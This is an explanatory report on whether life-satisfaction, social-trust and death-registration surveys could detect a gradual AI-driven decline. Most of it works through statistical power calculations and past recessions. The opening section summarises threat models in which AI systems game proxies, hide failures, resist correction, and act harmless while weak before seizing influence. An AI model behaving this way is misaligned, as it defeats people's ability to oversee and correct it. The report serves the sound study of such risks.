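# Can wellbeing and social-trust surveys detect a slow decline caused by AI?

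## The predicted decline and the surveys that might show it

Wellbeing surveys ask a sample of people how their lives are going. Social-trust surveys ask people whether they trust others, and health statistics record deaths and their causes. Governments, economists and sociologists use these figures to track how a population is doing over decades, and the oldest series cover several wars, recessions and pandemics.

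Some accounts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) describe a gradual worsening of human life and human influence, with no single disaster to mark it. Somebody would have to notice such a decline before entrenchment, the point after which it would be very hard to reverse. The same existing surveys and death records might give that warning, depending partly on what kind of decline the accounts predict and partly on how small a change these sources can detect.

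### Two accounts of slow failure

The older account, *What failure looks like* by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, improves by trial and error against a score. It can therefore become very good at persuading people to vote for a candidate, because votes are easy to count. It is harder to train AI to help people work out whether they should vote for that candidate, because there is no quick way to score that help.

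Christiano argues that people will try to get around this by giving AI systems proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what they really want. Over time, the proxies and the real aims diverge. A police force run this way reduces complaints and raises the public's reported sense of security, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding its own failures and suppressing complaints. Companies stay profitable, but more and more of the profit comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors' shares keep rising in value, but the investors have less and less influence over anything.

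The decline could be comfortable for ordinary people at first. Christiano expects that people "really will be getting richer for a while". Many would have a vague sense that something had gone wrong and might vote for reformers, but without a clear idea of what to reform. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. In his story, looking prosperous and reported life satisfaction are both among the easily measured goals, so a happiness survey might not work as a warning.

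Entrenchment is gradual in this account. Early on, people can spot a bad proxy and replace it. Later, fixing the proxies becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that over to AI systems as well, and those systems pursue measurable targets of their own. Eventually, the AI systems resist any large attempt to correct them. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when most informed people agreed that things had gone wrong.

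The second half of his essay describes a more abrupt failure. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. While they are weak, their best strategy is to be useful and look harmless, which can include helping people feel happy. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the influence-seeking systems would have no more reason to cooperate. Nearly all the visible harm in this version comes after these systems are entrenched, so a wellbeing survey taken the year before might show excellent results.

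*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system seeks power. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests reasonably well because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also have explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, but much of their influence comes from being needed. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Losses in one area also speed up losses in the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. The paper calls this step-by-step loss of influence gradual disempowerment.

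Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans lose their share of influence while their standard of living holds up or even improves. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. Entrenchment seems most likely to happen during relative disempowerment, which prosperity can hide. Once a state no longer needs its people's work and taxes, they have lost the means to force a change of course, whatever their income. Life evaluations (people's ratings of their lives as a whole) could therefore stay level throughout the period when the decline was still easy to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues call for monitoring, but the measures they propose track human influence directly and do not include wellbeing surveys.

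Neither account includes a timetable for the slow phase, though its length affects whether surveys could detect it. In the comments under the essay, Christiano conceded that the period "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and suggested on the order of a year between things going wrong and an open takeover. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, replied that such halfway conditions are unstable. He argued that people who still have reasonably well-behaved AI will use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who have lost that ability will soon lose everything else. A survey that runs every two years would take only one reading during a two-year slow phase, which can't show a trend. It would take five during a ten-year phase, which is enough to look for one.

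### Why surveys enter the dispute

Many readers doubt that any of this is likely. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* accepts that easy goals attract more optimization than hard ones, but does not see why the first half of Christiano's story is probable enough to worry about. A different complaint is that stories of AI catastrophe cannot be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. They argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about the systems that come before them.

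Barnett and colleagues criticize predictions of sudden extinction. A prediction of slow decline should be easier to test, since its early stages could in principle be observed. Their criticism easily extends to an argument they do not make themselves: if life is getting worse, surveys should show it, and since surveys show no general worsening, the decline is not happening.

Recent figures give this argument some support. The World Happiness Report (2026) compared average life evaluations in 2006–2010 with those in 2023–2025 and found significant gains in 79 of 136 countries and significant losses in 41. In the United States, life expectancy at birth reached a record 79 years in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline in 2024* (2026). The death rate then fell another 4.6% in 2025, to 689.2 per 100,000 people, the lowest on record according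 to *Provisional Data* (Tsai, 2026).

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the time between 2006 and 2025 had passed before chatbots came into general use, so the happiness comparison mainly reflects other things. Both accounts of slow failure also allow for a prosperous early phase, when good readings would be roughly what they predict. The end of this report considers how far that protects the accounts from this evidence and how far it makes them untestable.

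Optimists such as Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, with people observing and correcting problems along the way, as they did with cars and planes. But a loss of one or two tenths of a point in a nation's life satisfaction is harder to observe than a car crash, so for such a problem the optimistic case depends on having a measure sensitive enough to detect it.

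### The instruments

The polling company Gallup has run its World Poll since 2005 and has worked in more than 160 countries. It interviews people by telephone where at least 80% of the population has a telephone or where telephone polling is customary, and face to face in most of the developing world. Its life-evaluation question is the Cantril ladder. In the World Happiness Report's wording, respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top step is the best possible life "for you" and the bottom step is the worst, and choose the step on which they "personally feel" they stand at present. Respondents decide for themselves what a good life consists of.

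The World Happiness Report bases its rankings on Gallup's ladder answers, so a fall that appears in both the report and Gallup's data is only one piece of evidence. A research centre at the University of Oxford publishes the report in partnership with Gallup. The rankings combine three years of interviews to reduce random error, which also makes them slower to show a change. The 2025 ranking, for example, used interviews from 2022 to 2024. If a country's average dropped by 0.3 points in a single year and the yearly samples were equal in size, the three-year figure would at first drop by only 0.1.

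The longest American record of trust is the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has conducted since 1972. NORC asks adults whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful, and records "it depends" as a separate answer. The share who say most people can be trusted is the usual measure of generalized trust. NORC also asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. It completed 3,309 interviews in the main 2024 sample, but since 1988 it has put many of its regular questions to a random two-thirds of respondents, so a question treated that way in 2024 would have had about 2,200 answers.

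The next General Social Survey data will probably be archived in the late spring of 2027. Cal State Fullerton's *Sociology Professor to Add Questions to 2026 General Social Survey* (2026) gives April to November 2026 as the interviewing period, and NORC archives its data about six months after interviewing ends.

Officials record each death and its cause, without relying on anyone's account of how they feel. The CDC, the US public health agency, believes that the system captures more than 99% of deaths in the country. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3,094,593 deaths for 2025. A full count has no sampling error, and on a simple model of independent deaths, chance typically moves the yearly total by only about 1,760, or 0.06%. The count is therefore far more precise than any survey, but it can miss a decline, because a society can become much worse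 to live in without more people dying.

| Instrument | What it records | Size | Frequency | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup World Poll | Cantril ladder, 0 to 10 | Usually at least 1,000 people aged 15 and over per country | Twice a year, yearly or every second year, depending on the country | 2005 |
| World Happiness Report | Gallup's ladder answers, averaged over three years | Usually 3,000 or more per country | Yearly | 2012, with data from 2005 |
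| General Social Survey | Generalized trust; happiness in three grades | Target of 1,500 at first; 3,309 in 2024 | Almost yearly until 1994, then mostly every second year | 1972 |
| US death registration | Deaths, by age and cause | Every registered death | Continuous, with yearly reports | 1900 in ten states and Washington, D.C.; all states from 1933 |

### "No change found" and "no change"

Suppose a country's true average on the ladder falls from 7.0 to 6.9 in a year. This would happen if one adult in ten moved down a full step and everyone else stayed put. In a country with 50 million adults, five million people would then have noticeably worse lives.

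Suppose a pollster interviews a perfectly random sample of 1,000 people in each year, and individual answers have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, of 2 points. Either sample may by chance include too many cheerful or miserable people, and the resulting gap between its average and the true one is called sampling error. The typical size of this error, the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, here 2/√1,000, or about 0.063 points. The change between the two years includes sampling error from both samples, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 0.089 points.

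By convention, pollsters treat a difference as statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance, if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 0.175 points. When nothing has changed, 5% of comparisons will still exceed that threshold. Across 140 countries with no real change, that would produce about seven significant results, half of them declines. A significant fall in a single country is therefore weak evidence of a real decline.

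Missing a real decline is the more dangerous mistake here. Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a change of a given size when the change is real. For the true fall of 0.1 points in this example, the power is about 20%. Four times out of five, the pollster would correctly report no significant change even though five million people had dropped a step. The true fall would have to reach 0.25 points for the power to reach 80%, the level researchers commonly ask for. By pooling the interviews into two separate three-year averages, with 3,000 interviews in each, the pollster would still detect the fall of 0.1 only about half the time, and collecting the data would take six years.

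So a test can find no change even when the country has changed. It helps to look at the range of changes that the data leave open. Suppose the two samples show a drop of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated surveys, then runs from a fall of about 0.23 to a rise of about 0.13. The survey has ruled out a collapse, but not a fall of 0.1 or 0.2 points. Anyone claiming that life has not got worse must first name the smallest fall that would matter, then show that the interval excludes any fall that large or larger.

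Real surveys do somewhat worse than this example. The General Social Survey's *Attachment C*, on sampling, cautions that textbook significance tests assume simple random samples, whereas the GSS draws its respondents in geographic clusters. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 clustered interviews usually carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. Gallup's face-to-face samples are clustered too.

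## The smallest decline an annual survey can detect

The fall in a national average equals the share of people harmed multiplied by their average loss. If 10% of adults each lose half a point on the Cantril ladder, the average falls by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 points. It would fall by the same amount if 1% of adults lost five points each, or if everyone lost 0.05 points, so nobody could distinguish these cases using the average alone.

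The average score falls by 0.5 points if half of all adults go down one step, and by 0.2 points if one in five do. We then need to work out which of these falls a yearly survey would detect, and how long it would take.

### Comparing two years

The simple random sample in the earlier example leaves out weighting. Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that are too rare in their sample, which makes the average more representative but less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and clustering raise the variance of an estimate, and it enters the standard error like this:

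standard error = SD × √(design effect ÷ n)

Here SD is the standard deviation of individual answers and n is the number of interviews. If the SD is 2.2 points, the design effect is 1.4 and n is 1,000, the standard error is 2.2 × √(1.4 ÷ 1,000), or 0.082 points. A design effect of 1.4 means that 1,000 interviews provide as much information as about 714 from a simple random sample.

For a change between two years the standard error is again √2 times as large, or 0.116, and the bar for significance is again 1.96 standard errors. A true change of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because measured changes scatter on both sides of the true one. For it to pass 80% of the time, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), a paper on experiments in online marketplaces, gives the same rule in general form:

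minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the change

With these inputs, the smallest year-to-year decline that the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting is 2.80 × 0.116, or 0.33 points. That is equivalent to one adult in three going down a full step.

Halving the detectable change takes four times as many interviews. To detect the fall of 0.05 points, Gallup would need about 42,500 interviews in each of the two years. People can reasonably disagree about whether the World Poll is big enough, partly because the answer depends on the size of the fall. After Babel's *A Debate on the Strengths, Limitations, Uses and Misuses* includes one contributor's calculation that 143 respondents per period are enough to test a 16-point fall in the percentage of young Americans who are thriving. That is correct, but a four-point fall would take about 16 times as many, roughly 2,300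 per period, and the World Poll interviewed only 470 Americans aged 15 to 24 from 2018 to 2023.

Pooling three years of interviews before comparing reduces the minimum detectable effect from 0.33 to 0.19 points. Country ranks remain imprecise even after this averaging. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the World Happiness Report chapter that contains the rankings, places the United States 23rd for 2023–2025 with 6.816 points, but the 95% interval for its rank runs from 12th to 30th. Only 0.28 points separated the countries in those two places. A reported drop of five or ten places may therefore be only sampling error.

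According to the World Happiness Report's *Data Sharing* page, the only life evaluations anyone can download free are three-year averages and their confidence intervals. Other World Poll data require a request or a subscription. Consecutive averages share two of their three years, so ten years of data give eight averages but only three that do not overlap. Someone who plots all eight as separate readings will see a smoother line than the yearly data would give, and will be too confident in any slope.

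### A steady decline over several years

Comparing two points wastes the years in between. A better test for a slow decline fits a straight line through all the yearly averages and asks whether its slope differs from zero. If each yearly average has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the survey years from their midpoint)

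For T consecutive yearly surveys, that sum is T(T² − 1) ÷ 12. Ten surveys give 10 × 99 ÷ 12 = 82.5, whose square root is 9.08. With sampling error alone, σ is 0.082. Dividing it by 9.08 gives a standard error of 0.009 for the slope, and multiplying that by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable trend of 0.025 points a year. Comparing only the first and last surveys would raise the minimum to 0.036 points a year.

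Running a survey for more years improves its ability to detect a slow decline much more than interviewing more people each year. The variance of the estimated slope falls roughly with the cube of the number of years, so doubling the length of the series cuts the smallest detectable annual decline by a factor of about 2.8. Doubling the number of interviews each year cuts it by a factor of 1.4 at most.

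These figures leave out year-level noise, meaning temporary changes in a national average that don't come from sampling. An election, a spike in fuel prices or a month of bad news can briefly shift answers across a whole country. Gallup's survey is quite exposed to this noise. Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026) reports that interviewers in many countries finish the yearly survey in two to four weeks, so a country's figure for the year may reflect one unusual month.

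If year-level noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the total error becomes √(0.082² + 0.10²), or 0.130 points, because the variances of independent errors add. The minimum detectable trend over ten years then rises from 0.025 to 0.040 points a year.

Bad years also tend to follow one another. Autocorrelation measures this tendency. At 0.3, a year 0.10 points below the trend is followed on average by one 0.03 points below it. Ten years of such data contain fewer than ten independent readings, so the usual correction multiplies the standard error by √((1 + 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3)), or 1.36. This raises the minimum detectable trend to 0.054 points a year.

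That last figure is slightly too high. Gallup draws a new face-to-face sample each time, so sampling errors should not carry over from one survey to the next, and the factor of 1.36 is too large for a series of only ten points. An exact calculation that applies the carry-over only to the year-level noise gives 0.046.

In a short series, however, the analyst has to estimate the year-level noise from the scatter of only a few points around the fitted line. That estimate is poor, which raises the smallest decline the survey can detect. To allow for the uncertainty, the analyst replaces 1.96 and 0.84 with larger values from Student's t distribution. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) likewise adds two t values in its formula for detectable effects. A line fitted through ten points leaves eight degrees of freedom (points minus the two quantities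 that define the line), which raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.20. With five points it is 4.16. The table applies these values to the year-level and autocorrelated cases.

| Yearly surveys | Sampling error only | With year-level noise of 0.10 | With noise autocorrelated at 0.3 | Year-level noise, t values | Autocorrelated noise, t values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.115 | 0.156 | 0.170 | 0.232 |
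| 10 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

*Minimum detectable trend in ladder points per year, with 80% power. Assumed: SD 2.2, design effect 1.4, 1,000 interviews a year.*

Over five annual surveys, a decline of 0.170 to 0.232 points a year adds up to 0.7 to 0.9 points. Very few countries outside war or economic collapse decline that quickly. If the slow phase of an AI-driven decline lasted only five years, an annual survey of 1,000 people would probably miss a smaller decline.

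Analysts can detect a smaller decline if they also use surveys from before it began. Suppose the average stays flat for 20 yearly surveys and then starts to fall steadily. With year-level noise of 0.10 and no autocorrelation, five further surveys could detect a fall of 0.054 a year, less than half of the 0.115 detectable from five surveys alone. Gallup's record is now long enough in many countries for this. But the calculation assumes that the old level would otherwise have continued, and that the analyst fixed the starting date in advance instead of picking the year that gives the most striking bend. If the analyst must also estimate a slope in the earlier record, the smallest detectable fall rises to 0.071 a year.

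An analyst who cares only about declines could also use a one-sided test, which lowers the cutoff for significance from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors. That reduces every threshold based on the 2.80 multiplier by about 11%. But when there is no real change, the test would report a decline 5% of the time, up from 2.5% with a two-sided test.

### How many years it takes

Environmental scientists faced the same problem with records of ozone and temperature, where a small trend lies under a lot of weather. Elizabeth Weatherhead and colleagues, in *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (1998), turned the calculation round to give the number of years a monitoring programme would need:

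years = [3.3 × (σ ÷ |b|) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

In the formula, σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, b is the trend per year, and φ is the autocorrelation from one month to the next. The value 3.3 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting the trend.

The formula assumes monthly readings, and copying it directly to a yearly survey gives answers that are far too optimistic. With one reading a year instead of twelve, the expression inside the bracket needs an extra factor of √12. For a fall of 0.02 points a year and the noise assumed above, the original version gives about nine and a half years and the corrected one nearly 22. Replacing 3.3 with 2.80, for the usual 80% power, gives

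years = [2.80 × √12 × (σ ÷ |b|) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

where σ and φ now describe yearly noise. With σ at 0.130 and φ at 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Fall per year | Years to detect it | Total fall by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 19 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 0.3 |
| 0.005 | 49 | 0.2 |

The last row corresponds to one adult in ten losing half a point over a decade. Even if that loss continued at the same pace, an annual survey would take about half a century to detect it. A slower decline does less damage before somebody detects it, but it leaves more time for entrenchment. None of these figures includes the delay before publication.

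The wait is proportional to the noise raised to the power of two-thirds, so halving the noise would shorten it by only 37%. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 interviews a year would shorten it by only about 11%, because most of the noise comes from year-to-year swings in the country itself rather than from sampling. Even if Gallup interviewed every adult, the wait would shrink by only about 16%.

### Testing the assumptions

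The assumed sample size is realistic. *Statistical Appendix* (Helliwell, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of ladder answers by country and year up to 2022. The United States had roughly 1,000 in most years and just over 2,000 in two years. The numbers vary more elsewhere, from 500 to 2,001 in New Zealand and from 750 to 13,408 in the United Kingdom. On the assumptions above, the standard error is 0.116 points for a year with 500 answers and 0.082 for a year with 1,000.

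Design effects, which Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* lists for each survey, vary even more. In the first round (2005–2006), they ranged from 1.00 in Haiti to 3.71 in South Korea. Applying an assumed SD of 2.2 to some of Gallup's published figures shows how much this variation matters.

| Country and year | Interviews | Design effect | Equivalent random sample | Detectable change between two such years |
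|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2005–06 | 1,001 | 1.26 | 794 | 0.31 |
| Haiti, 2005–06 | 505 | 1.00 | 505 | 0.39 |
| South Korea, 2005–06 | 1,100 | 3.71 | 296 | 0.51 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2023 | 1,021 | 1.07 | 954 | 0.28 |
| Singapore, 2023 | 1,000 | 1.99 | 503 | 0.39 |
| India, 2023 | 3,009 | 1.41 | 2,134 | 0.19 |

The published design effects are also too low for countries where Gallup interviews face to face. Gallup computes them from the weights alone and says in a footnote to the same document that they leave out the intraclass correlation, the degree to which people in the same cluster resemble one another. Its interviewers work in 100 to 125 clusters, with eight or ten interviews in each. The standard adjustment multiplies the design effect by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With ten interviews and an assumed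 ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. A published design effect of 1.4 then becomes 2.03, and the minimum detectable effect between two years rises from 0.33 to 0.39. The entry for India is therefore too favourable. Gallup advises anyone basing decisions on the margin of error to use software that accounts for the clusters.

Results in the World Happiness Report are roughly consistent with the assumed SD and design effect, taken together. Under those assumptions, a country surveyed every year, with about 1,000 interviews each time, would need a change of at least 0.12 points between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025 for the change to be significant. In endnotes to their chapter, Helliwell and colleagues report that all the significant rises were at least 0.15 points and all the significant falls at least 0.11.

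The year-level noise of 0.10 is the weakest input. It can be tested against actual yearly swings, because with total noise of 0.130, the change from one year to the next should have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The Happier Lives Institute's *6 lessons about world happiness from the World Happiness Report* plots yearly figures instead of three-year averages and reports that the United States regained nearly 0.5 points in 2024 after a low the year before. That is 2.7 times the expected standard deviation and should happen about once in 160 comparisons. China also had a drop in 2024 that almost erased its recent gains. Gallup usually interviews around 3,500 people or more there, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

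Two countries provide limited evidence, and some of the movement may be due to Gallup changing how it found American respondents for 2024. It is still prudent to test a larger value for year-level noise. Raising it to 0.20, with no autocorrelation, increases the minimum detectable trend over ten surveys from 0.040 to 0.067 points a year. Adding autocorrelation of 0.3 and using t values raises the minimum above 0.10.

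The American figures also show how unreliable two-point comparisons are. The Happier Lives Institute puts the United States 0.25 points lower in 2024 than in 2006. The same comparison ending in 2023 would have given a fall of roughly 0.7, and starting from the 2007 peak of 7.5 would change the result again. A fall of 0.25 over 18 years averages 0.014 points a year, which is about the smallest trend detectable in a series of that length with year-level noise of 0.10 and no autocorrelation.

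Gallup asks the same ladder question in a much larger American survey, the National Health and Well-Being Index. *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low* reports 22,125 interviews for 2025. With the assumed SD and design effect, comparing two years of that size could detect a difference of 0.07 points. But year-level noise of 0.10 raises the threshold for detecting a lasting change back to 0.40. The survey's main advantage is that it runs monthly or quarterly, with 176 measurement periods since January 2008, so an analyst can see when shocks begin and fade instead of inferring this from one reading a year.

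The share of adults whom Gallup classes as thriving fell from 59.2% in June 2021 to 48.0% at the end of 2025. Gallup counts people as thriving if they rate their present life at 7 or more and expect to rate it at 8 or more in five years. If each reading rested on about 5,500 interviews, the smallest detectable fall would have been just over three points, so sampling error can't explain a fall of 11. But June 2021 was the highest reading in the series, so measuring from there exaggerates any underlying trend. Gallup also attributes much of the change to falling expectations of the future.

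### A percentage asked every second year

Each answer to the General Social Survey's trust question either counts as trusting or does not, so the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of trusting answers. If 33% of respondents say most people can be trusted, 2,200 people answer, and the design effect is 1.5, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect between two surveys is then 4.9 points, equivalent to a fall from 33% to about 28%.

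A survey run every second year covers ten years with six readings. The squared distances of their dates from the midpoint sum to 70, not far below the 82.5 for ten yearly surveys. If sampling error is the only error, the minimum detectable trend is 0.41 points a year, or about four points over the decade. Eleven surveys over 20 years could detect a trend of 0.16 points a year, or a little over three points in all.

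If we add an assumed year-level noise of 1.5 points and use t values, because six readings leave only four degrees of freedom, the smallest decline detectable over ten years more than doubles to 0.86 points a year, or almost nine points in total. Over 20 years, it would be about six points in total. If a third of adults trust others at the start, a nine-point decline means that more than a quarter of them no longer do.

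Over a slow phase of four years, the survey would give at most three readings. If they are evenly spaced, the middle one doesn't affect the slope of a fitted line, so the test only compares the first and last. The threshold is therefore the same 4.9 points, before allowing for any year-level noise.

### Many countries at once

Averaging across countries reduces noise that is independent between countries. If 140 equally weighted countries each have total noise of 0.130 points, the noise in their average is 0.130 ÷ √140, or 0.011 points. The minimum detectable effect between two years is then 0.043 points, compared with 0.51 points for a single country.

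But averaging across countries does not remove shocks that hit most of them at once, such as a pandemic or a worldwide rise in food prices. If 0.05 of the 0.10 in year-level noise were common to all countries, the detectable change in the joint average would rise from 0.043 to 0.20 points, and adding more countries would barely lower it. The common part may usually be small, since Gallup reports a median life rating across countries of 5.9 in 2024, on par with 2022 and 2023. However, those were three calm years, so they are weak evidence about years with a large shock.

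The right average also depends on the question. The Happier Lives Institute calculates a world average of 5.5 points for 2024 with countries weighted equally, so that Iceland counts as much as India, and 5.3 with people weighted equally. Either version dilutes a decline that only some countries share. Suppose life evaluations fell by 0.3 points in the 20 countries that had gone furthest in replacing human work with AI, and stayed level in the other 120. The equal-weight average would fall by 0.043, which is at the limit of detection even without shared shocks. An average of those 20 countries alone could reveal a change of 0.11, so the 0.3-point decline would be obvious. An analyst would have to name the 20 before looking at the results, because almost any set of 140 countries contains 20 whose scores happened to fall.

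If 140 countries are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 97% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant fall in any given year, even if none has changed. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. This raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 3.57 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect between two years from 0.33 to 0.51 points.

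Year-level noise adds many more false positives, because a test that allows only for sampling error does not distinguish a real but temporary dip from a lasting decline. With year-level noise of 0.10, about 21% of comparisons between two years would be significant in countries with no lasting change. Among 140 such countries, about 30 would show a significant change each year, and half of those would appear to be declines.

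The World Happiness Report found significant changes in 120 of 136 countries between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, with 79 rises and 41 falls. At these rates, if no country had changed, sampling error alone would have produced about seven significant results. Adding year-level noise of 0.10 would have raised that to about 29, and noise of 0.20 to about 62. Since the report found 120, most of those changes must be more than noise.

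Many of the changes were also very large. Helliwell and colleagues report that 21 countries gained a point or more, most of them in Central and Eastern Europe, and eight lost more than a point, mainly in or near zones of major conflict. Among western industrial countries, scores fell significantly in 15 and rose only in Portugal, Iceland, Germany and Finland.

The midpoints of the two periods are 16 years apart. Pooled samples of this size can detect a total change of 0.17 points over that time if sampling error is the only noise, or 0.27 points with year-level noise of 0.10. This is between 0.01 and 0.02 points a year, so the comparison can detect many declines that would be too slow to detect over five years. But 30% of countries already show a significant fall, so a fall in one more would hardly stand out.

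## How life evaluations responded to the Great Recession and COVID-19

The calculations so far assume that people rate their lives lower when their lives get worse. The Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic can be used to test that assumption because both did a great deal of harm. If life evaluations hardly moved during either, a flat trend in survey responses would be weak evidence against a slower and milder decline.

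### The ladder during the financial crisis

Gallup began telephoning 1,000 American adults a day on 2 January 2008, some months before the worst of the crisis. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Deaton, 2012) analysed the first three years of these interviews, about a million. In that time unemployment rose from 4.8% to a peak of 10.6% in January 2010. The S&P 500, an index of American share prices, fell to 40% of its 2007 high by March 2009 and then more than doubled.

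Life evaluations fell sharply around the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and stayed low into the following spring. By the end of 2010 they had largely recovered, even though unemployment was still about twice its level at the start of 2008.

Americans' ratings of their lives followed share prices more closely than they followed jobs or pay. Most Americans have no financial interest in the stock market, so Deaton guesses that investors and survey respondents were both reacting to the same news about the future. He acknowledges that the pattern may be specific to this recession. If it is more general, these ratings would be poor at detecting the decline that Christiano describes, in which share prices keep rising while shareholders lose control.

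### Asking about politics first

The largest single movement in the original data followed a change to Gallup's questionnaire and had nothing to do with the economy. On 6 April 2009 the average rating jumped by an amount that would normally require income per head to more than double, and nothing in that day's news could explain it.

Because 2008 was an election year, Gallup's interviewers had been asking about politics immediately before the ladder question. In January 2009, Gallup began randomly assigning half of each day's respondents to go straight to the ladder question, while the other half still heard the political questions first. Those who had just been asked about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower, which was as large as the fall in the uncorrected ladder during 2008. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the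 average by as much.

On 6 April Gallup added a buffer question after the political ones, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap shrank to less than 0.1 points, which produced the jump. The remaining gap disappeared in August, when Gallup cut the political questions from two to one.

In the original series, Americans appeared to have more than recovered by the spring of 2009. To correct it, Deaton used people's answers about their standard of living, given later in the survey, to estimate how they would have answered the ladder question in 2008 without the political questions. He also had to correct the standard-of-living answers, because people who had heard the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied, even though about 16 other questions came between the ladder and the standard-of-living question. After both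 corrections, the average ladder score was 7.07 in January 2008 and 6.99 in December 2010. Gallup made a similar correction to its published figures, which raised the 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8.

Something similar happened in Canada's General Social Survey, which is separate from the American one. Average life satisfaction fell by 0.78 points between 2014 and 2015. The survey's theme changes each year, and it had moved from crime in 2014 to time use in 2015. *Survey framing and mode effects in life satisfaction responses on Canadian social surveys* (Wavrock, Schellenberg and Boulet, 2023) attributes 0.44 points of the fall to the change of theme, or 0.57 points if a 2019 survey on safety is left out of the crime group. Questions such as whether people feel trapped in a daily routine seem to lower the ratings that follow. Questions about a long list of crimes may raise them by reminding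 most people that they haven't been victims. In a Canadian health survey that kept the same theme, average life satisfaction changed by only 0.02 points from 2017 to 2019.

A significance test does not protect against this. Canada's samples had 33,127 and 17,390 respondents, so with the standard deviation and design effect assumed earlier, a fall of 0.78 is more than 30 standard errors.

Keeping the questionnaire the same removes most of the question-order bias from a trend, because a constant bias cancels out, but changing it partway through can create a false trend. For example, if a pollster put political questions before the ladder question in only the last five of ten yearly surveys, and this lowered answers by 0.6 points, a fitted line would fall by 0.09 points a year even if people's lives stayed the same. That is more than twice the smallest trend that ten surveys could detect with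 year-level noise of 0.10 points.

### Why a severe recession barely shows in the average

Deaton also calculated how far the average should have fallen. Among people interviewed in 2010, the unemployed rated their lives 0.82 points lower than full-time employees who were similar in other respects. If unemployment rises by five percentage points, the national average should fall by 0.05 × 0.82, or 0.041 points. A 5% fall in everyone's income should lower it by another 0.02 points. The predicted total fall is 0.06 points, close to the measured fall of 0.08.

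By this calculation, the ladder worked roughly as it should. Unemployment is terrible for people who lose their jobs, but even this recession put only about one more person in twenty out of work. Under the assumptions above, a survey of 1,000 people a year would have about an 8% chance of detecting a fall of 0.06 points. Deaton concluded that measures like these respond to passing events but miss changes in material conditions.

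His argument applies to harm that falls heavily on a small minority, so AI that put 5% of adults out of work would also be hard to detect in ladder scores. The argument is much weaker for a loss that nearly everybody shares, and the pandemic came closer to that. Jon Clifton, Gallup's chief executive, wrote in Diplomatic Courier in 2022 that 80% of people worldwide had told Gallup the pandemic affected their lives, including 45% who said it affected them a lot. If the ladder scores of that 45% had each dropped by half a point, the world average would have fallen by more than 0.2 points.

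### The flat averages of 2020

Average life evaluations did not fall detectably in the first year of COVID-19. *Happiness, trust, and deaths under COVID-19* (Helliwell, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared Gallup's 2020 interviews in 95 countries with those from 2017 to 2019. Life evaluations rose by an average of 0.036 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.11. Life evaluations rose significantly in 26 countries and fell significantly in 20.

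People reported more sadness and worry, but they did not rate their lives as a whole any lower. The share who had felt sad for much of the previous day rose from 23.2% to 26.1%, and the share who had felt worried rose from 38.4% to 41.5%.

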